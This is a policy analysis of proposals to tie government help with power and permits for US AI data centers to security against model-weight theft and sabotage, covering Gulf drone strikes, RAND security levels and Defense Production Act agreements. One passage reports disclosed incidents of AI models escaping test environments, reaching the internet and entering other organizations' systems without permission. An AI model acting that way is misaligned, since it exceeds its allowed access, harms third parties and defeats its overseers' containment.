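Datta and Fist did not predict any of this. Their reports are mostly about theft. Part III lists sabotage and "denial operations" among the subjects on which intelligence agencies should advise companies, and Fist has warned about drone strikes on data centers in general, but neither was central to their case against the Gulf.

A thief can give a rival state a working copy of the model, while a drone strike destroys equipment without giving the attacker the model. A developer that keeps copies of its weights elsewhere would still lose months of work and a great deal of money. Epoch AI puts the cost of the full 1 GW cluster at $37.9 billion. The strikes are therefore strong evidence that American computing capacity is safer at home, where no hostile neighbor can launch thousands of drones at it, but they are not evidence that the weights are easier to steal in Abu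 Dhabi.

### Are investors staying?

Defenders of the Gulf's plans say the strikes have changed little. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), a May analysis for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the region still has its money, its cheap energy and its position between large markets. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said that month that his country was "doubling down" on American technology. Brookfield, a large investment firm, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead.

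Soliman also argues that the Gulf can defend its data centers. By May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones hit something, so about 95% did no direct damage. That is an impressive record for defending a country, but it is less reassuring for the owner of a single expensive data center. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attack with 20 drones has about a 64% chance of at least one hit, and Amazon's experience suggests that a few hits can shut a site for months. Defenses concentrated around a data center might do better than the average, but they would add to its cost.

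Soliman points to Taiwan's chip factories and Ukraine's arms makers to show that threatened industries often grow. Those companies were in their home countries and had few other places to go, whereas Amazon and OpenAI can build in Ohio. Soliman concedes that American technology companies tolerate less risk than Gulf governments and that some are waiting to see how the war ends.

The geographic argument for the Gulf is better, but it applies only to inference. A request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to make the round trip to the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 to the East Coast of the United States. Users notice that difference when they talk to a model, but it doesn't matter for training. So the Gulf could remain a good place to serve models even if every American company trained at home.

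Recent deals fit that pattern. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering government services, investment and energy, along with a five-year plan to bring its models to Emirati businesses and schools. Gulf funds were also reportedly in talks to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for the company (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Gulf funds can keep investing in American AI even if American companies don't commit their next training runs to the Gulf.

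The war does weaken the Gulf's commercial pull, which Datta and Fist feared most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment estimate that an 18-month delay caused by the war would drop the UAE from first to fourth in their ranking, behind the United States, Finland and Canada.

### Building with allies

If the Gulf is too dangerous and electricity in the United States takes too long to get, companies could build in trusted countries such as Finland and Canada, an option that Datta and Fist hardly consider. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), by Egan of the Center for a New American Security, recommends keeping frontier training in "the United States and its closest allies," spreading other computing power among a wider group of partners, and strictly limiting China's access. The paper names Australia and the United Kingdom as trusted partners for frontier AI. Working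 with them could help the United States get around its own shortages.

A close ally offers much of the security that American soil does. Britain and Australia have capable intelligence agencies that already work closely with their American counterparts, and neither country is within easy range of a hostile army's drones. But by building in an allied country, the United States would give up its authority to search a building or prosecute an insider directly, depend on its ally's laws for oversight, and lose some of the economic benefit. Data centers also take longer to build in Britain than in the United States, so building there would not relieve an American shortage quickly. Canada and Finland look more promising on speed, though CNAS does not single them out as partners as it does Australia and Britain.

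The Institute for Progress (IFP) accepts large American data centers in other countries and concentrates on who runs them. It took this position, which Datta and Fist do not necessarily share, in December 2025, when it advised the Commerce Department on a new program to promote exports of American AI. For countries that are not close allies, IFP prefers cloud services operated by American companies to direct sales of chips, because an American operator can check its customers, see roughly how they use the computers and cut them off. IFP warns that direct sales give up "both visibility and control" once the chips cross the border.

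The institute also asks for minimum safeguards wherever foreign countries get direct access to a lot of advanced computing power, including cybersecurity requirements and anti-smuggling measures. One reason, which echoes Part III, is that companies that meet a high standard from the start are less likely to face sudden costs when export controls change. The institute advises against spending the program's money on the Gulf, where American companies are already expanding. It would rather support them in countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where they compete with Chinese firms.

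This advice is compatible with Datta and Fist's reports if companies train their best models at home and serve them abroad. But it relies on American operators to protect models abroad, which Part III treats as inherently less secure. If an American operator can guard a model well enough in Jakarta, it could presumably do so in London or Toronto, and the security case would then allow training in a close ally's country as well as in the United States.

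## The security conditions for government-supported data centers

Training a model in the United States protects it only if the company also pays for strong defenses. Datta and Fist argue that companies won't do this on their own, so the government should help them get electricity faster on condition that they do. They had good evidence for their claim about companies when they wrote. Their remedy is weaker, because a company that can get electricity without the government's help doesn't have to accept the security conditions.

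### Why companies spend too little on security

Datta and Fist point out in Part II of the Institute for Progress series that much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public. If a hostile state copied a model that could carry out cyberattacks, the developer might lose some business, but the hospitals and power companies the state attacked would suffer too. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing theft.

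The race between AI companies makes this worse. Each company might accept the delay that strong security causes if all the others did too, but none can force the others to accept it.

Companies have some reason to guard their weights, since a thief who copied them could sell access to the model. That may be reason enough to defend against ordinary criminals. Stopping a well-funded state costs much more, and Datta and Fist add in Part III that private companies generally lack the expertise to do it even if they are willing to pay.

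### What thieves have taken so far

Datta and Fist cite three cases of theft. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole information about the design of its technology. In March 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets for two Chinese firms. The secrets concerned Google's AI hardware, software and models. The same month, a federal review board reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that let them read the emails of senior American officials.

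None of these cases was a confirmed theft of a leading company's secret weights. Part II also mentions two models that people with early access leaked online, but the developers had intended to release both. The cases do show that thieves want AI companies' secrets and that even Microsoft can fail to keep Chinese state hackers out.

The OpenAI and Google cases also suggest that guarding data centers isn't enough, since the OpenAI hacker accessed a messaging system and the Google engineer was an employee. Datta and Fist partly address this by applying their conditions to the companies that use a data center as well as those that build and run it.

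RAND's 2024 report is better evidence of a general weakness because it compared developers' practices with the defenses they would need. The Institute for Progress (2025) told the government that no AI training data center could yet withstand routine attacks by the most capable states, but it expected that within a few years companies could build one that would.

Some incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 raise doubts about their security. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also reported incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. None of these incidents was a theft, and companies may protect their model weights far better than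 their test environments. But a company that overlooks a connection from a test environment to the internet could also overlook one that a thief might use. It is still unclear how well the leading companies protect their weights.

### Which attackers to defend against

RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers it can stop. SL1 is enough to stop amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend. SL2 and SL3 protect against more capable attackers, such as professional hackers and criminal groups. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable states, while SL5 might withstand their most determined operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion.

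Datta and Fist want the next generation of clusters to reach SL4, with planning for SL5 to follow. They call SL4 ambitious but probably attainable. Even SL4 would require new engineering. Amazon runs a cloud service for the CIA that is cut off from the internet, but Datta and Fist doubt it could support training across many thousands of chips. Designers of secure government computers have usually cared more about secrecy than speed or size.

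SL4 may be too low if Datta and Fist are right about how much the models will matter. A state that expected a stolen model to change the balance of power would not treat the theft as routine. A 5 GW cluster would cost about $173 billion, assuming 1.3 kW per chip and Part III's price of $45,000 per chip, so spending $1 billion on an attempt to steal its best model would be cheap by comparison. SL4 would still help by forcing the state to spend that much, but companies could not treat it as the final goal.

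### What companies would have to do

In Part III, Datta and Fist list seven existing standards that companies in a Special Compute Zone should meet. The standards fall into four groups:

| Area | Standards | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Highest level of the federal cybersecurity agency's "zero trust" model | Limit what an insider or a stolen login can reach |
| Certification | Defense Department's CMMC Level 3, NIST SP 800-171 and FedRAMP High | Protect sensitive unclassified data held by contractors and cloud companies |
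| Software | NIST's secure development framework and its AI supplement | Reduce the flaws that hackers can exploit |
| Hardware | NIST's FIPS 140-3 | Secure the devices that process and protect sensitive data |

NIST is the federal standards agency. CMMC Level 3 is the defense contractor certification meant for attackers such as state-backed hacking groups.

The access rules would probably protect best against the kinds of theft that have already happened. They require automated monitoring and limit each person to the access their job requires. A technician who maintains the cooling system, for example, couldn't read the weights, so a hacker who stole the technician's password couldn't either.

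Datta and Fist admit that these standards are not a complete or well-targeted defense for AI data centers. Several are meant for sensitive government information, whereas a training cluster has to protect model weights while thousands of chips are using them. Chips can also leak information through their electromagnetic emissions, which a nearby attacker could record.

The bigger gap is that Part III never names a RAND security level. It calls for protection against "the most sophisticated attackers", which sounds like SL5, but a company could meet all seven standards without reaching even SL4. An agreement between the government and a company would need a target that inspectors can test. In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal, Fist asks federal agencies to develop better specifications quickly. The Institute for Progress also wants the Defense Department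 to build a pilot SL4 cluster, which would show what works before officials require it of everyone. Companies that signed agreements in the meantime would follow weaker rules unless the government kept the right to update them.

### What the government would do

Part III recommends that agencies screen staff, guard shipments and stage test attacks. Data center operators would also get contacts in the intelligence agencies who could advise them on theft and sabotage. The National Security Agency would help identify the attacks a site is likely to face and look for weaknesses in its design. Officials and companies would share what they learned through a working group.

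The government would also pay for research on hardware. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia's latest chips can protect data during processing across a rack of servers, but not yet across a cluster. Someone who can physically open a leading chip also has a good chance of extracting the data it holds. The institute proposes a prize for enclosures that resist tampering without slowing the chips down.

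Government help would give companies knowledge they can't buy, but it wouldn't guarantee security. Even the NSA and the CIA are on Part II's list of organizations that have lost sensitive material.

### How the government would enforce the conditions

Datta and Fist would write the conditions into agreements under the Defense Production Act. Title III of the act lets the president lend money, commit to purchases and form partnerships with companies to expand production for national defense. The act counts energy production as part of national defense, so they argue the government could finance a data center's power supply and attach security terms to the loan. When they published Part III in February 2025, no president had used Title III for AI data centers.

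Other federal programs already work this way. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, applicants must promise not to expand certain work in countries such as China and show how they will protect secret manufacturing processes. The Commerce Department can demand regular reports and take money back from a company that breaks the terms. Electricity grid programs are a looser precedent. A 2009 program required every recipient of a smart-grid grant to submit a cybersecurity plan.

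Officials can enforce the CHIPS conditions because they can recover the money. They can't take back the benefit of a faster permit once the power plant is running. To keep leverage over a company after construction, they would need a loan or a lease on federal land that they could end if the company neglected security. Datta and Fist cite the CHIPS penalties with approval but don't propose any of their own.

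### One company's choice

Suppose a company wants to build a 5 GW cluster on federal land in Nevada. The government would lease it the land and shorten the environmental review. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president would order manufacturers to fill the company's orders for turbines and transformers first. A federal loan could help pay for geothermal wells, and 5 GW would need about 1,500 of them. In return, the company would have to meet the security standards, let agencies screen staff who have sensitive access, and accept regular test attacks.

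Datta and Fist don't estimate what this security would cost. If it added 10% to the price of the cluster, the company would pay about $17 billion more. The Carnegie Endowment's figures imply that getting power a year sooner would be worth about $27 billion, so the company would still come out $10 billion ahead. But it would lose that gain if the security work delayed the cluster by more than about four months. Screening and certification would therefore have to be fast as well as thorough.

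A company that declined the bargain could buy its own turbines or make a deal with a utility. Nothing in the proposal would then require it to protect its model weights better than it does now, and it would avoid costs that its rivals in the zones had to pay. This is a realistic choice because companies have built the largest American clusters without the bargain.

Title I would make declining riskier. Gas turbines are scarce, so when the government moves one buyer to the front of the line, the others wait longer. A company that stayed out while its rivals joined might wait years. That would strengthen the incentive to accept, but it would also make the bargain less voluntary than it first appears. A law that required the same security from every frontier developer would deal with the race more directly. But only Congress could pass such a law, and Datta and Fist confined Part III to what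 the president could do.

### Lawsuits and favoritism

The power to decide who gets turbines first is open to abuse. On ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider asked what would stop a president from giving them all to an ally with an AI company. Datta replied that an administration should seek political support even when it is sure of its legal authority. The act was due for renewal, which is usually bipartisan, and he suggested that Congress could use the renewal to fund AI infrastructure and add safeguards. His answer is sensible, but it makes the plan depend on Congress after all.

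Ben Della Rocca, who helped write President Biden's order on AI infrastructure, warned about lawsuits in the same interview. If the government stretches its national security powers too far, a court can halt a project while it hears the case. The company would then lose the time it had hoped to save by joining the program.

Part III's boldest legal idea runs this risk. Datta and Fist suggest that Title III might let agencies waive environmental reviews for high-priority projects, although they acknowledge that projects under the act have so far needed these reviews. Datta was more cautious on ChinaTalk, where he said the aim was to simplify procedures rather than escape environmental rules.

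### Screening and foreign researchers

Schneider's main doubt was about background checks. He said American AI companies need Chinese researchers, and that there would be no AI industry left if the FBI investigated every new Berkeley graduate with a doctorate in AI. The institute itself noted in its 2025 submission that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and it asked the government to make it easier for more to come.

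Neither Datta nor Fist answered Schneider on this point. Part III limits screening to people with access to sensitive information or hardware, but at an AI company that could include most of the research staff. If strict access rules let only a few researchers copy the weights or enter the server rooms, only those few need a thorough investigation. The Google case shows why a company still needs some screening.

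### Is delaying a theft worth the cost?

Fist thinks delaying theft is worthwhile, even if thieves eventually succeed, because companies will use their strongest models internally before releasing them. He told ChinaTalk they will do this partly to allow time to deal with possible misuse. Companies also often train a large, expensive model and then make a cheaper version for customers, so the large one may never have to leave a few well-guarded sites.

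A delay is most useful if it lasts longer than the gap between the two countries. In congressional testimony in April 2025, Fist (2025) estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models. If that gap held, a thief who took eight months to steal a model would gain little that Chinese developers could not have built by then. Fist conceded on ChinaTalk that there was "some hand-waving in this theory of victory", but he still thought it better than spending heavily on chips and power and then letting China have the results.

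Better protection against theft could make sabotage more likely. Schneider pointed out that a state which can steal American models has a reason not to attack the companies that make them. If it can't steal them, it may prefer to destroy the data centers, perhaps by flooding the servers with their own cooling water. Fist agreed that companies would need to spend heavily on defense against sabotage but had no estimate of the cost. This risk is a good reason to include physical protection in the conditions from the start.

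### What the government has done instead

Biden's January 2025 order came closest to the bargain Datta and Fist proposed. It opened land owned by the Defense and Energy Departments to AI data centers and, as Fist described it, tied help with loans and permits to security requirements. He and Datta objected that the order had no full plan for faster permits or for the turbine shortage, required clean energy when companies needed gas in the short term, and set security rules too weak to protect the most important technology.

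In his April 2025 testimony, Fist said the Energy Department was following up on the order by asking companies about leasing its land. He called this creating Special Compute Zones and urged the department to set new security requirements against theft and sabotage by nation-states. That July, President Trump revoked Biden's order and issued his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It offered large data centers federal land, financial support and faster environmental reviews, but did not require them to protect model weights in exchange.

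Trump's AI Action Plan came out the same day. A summary by the law firm Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), lists export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening among the plan's tools against foreign adversaries. The plan also called for new standards for high-security AI data centers, but these were for military and intelligence use, so a company could benefit from the push for faster construction without meeting them.

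According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 also aimed to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". The order called on the government to work with companies "collaboratively", a weaker measure than making security a condition of receiving power or permits.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, check that their controls work, hire independent auditors and have a committee of directors oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.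 Mascellino's account of it does not mention the theft of model weights or any help with power.

One advantage of the accord over Special Compute Zones is that it covers several leading rivals at once. According to Mascellino, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and the accord's measures could later be made law. The companies could use those standards to commit every signatory to protecting its model weights, but a signatory that fell short would not lose its power supply or permits.
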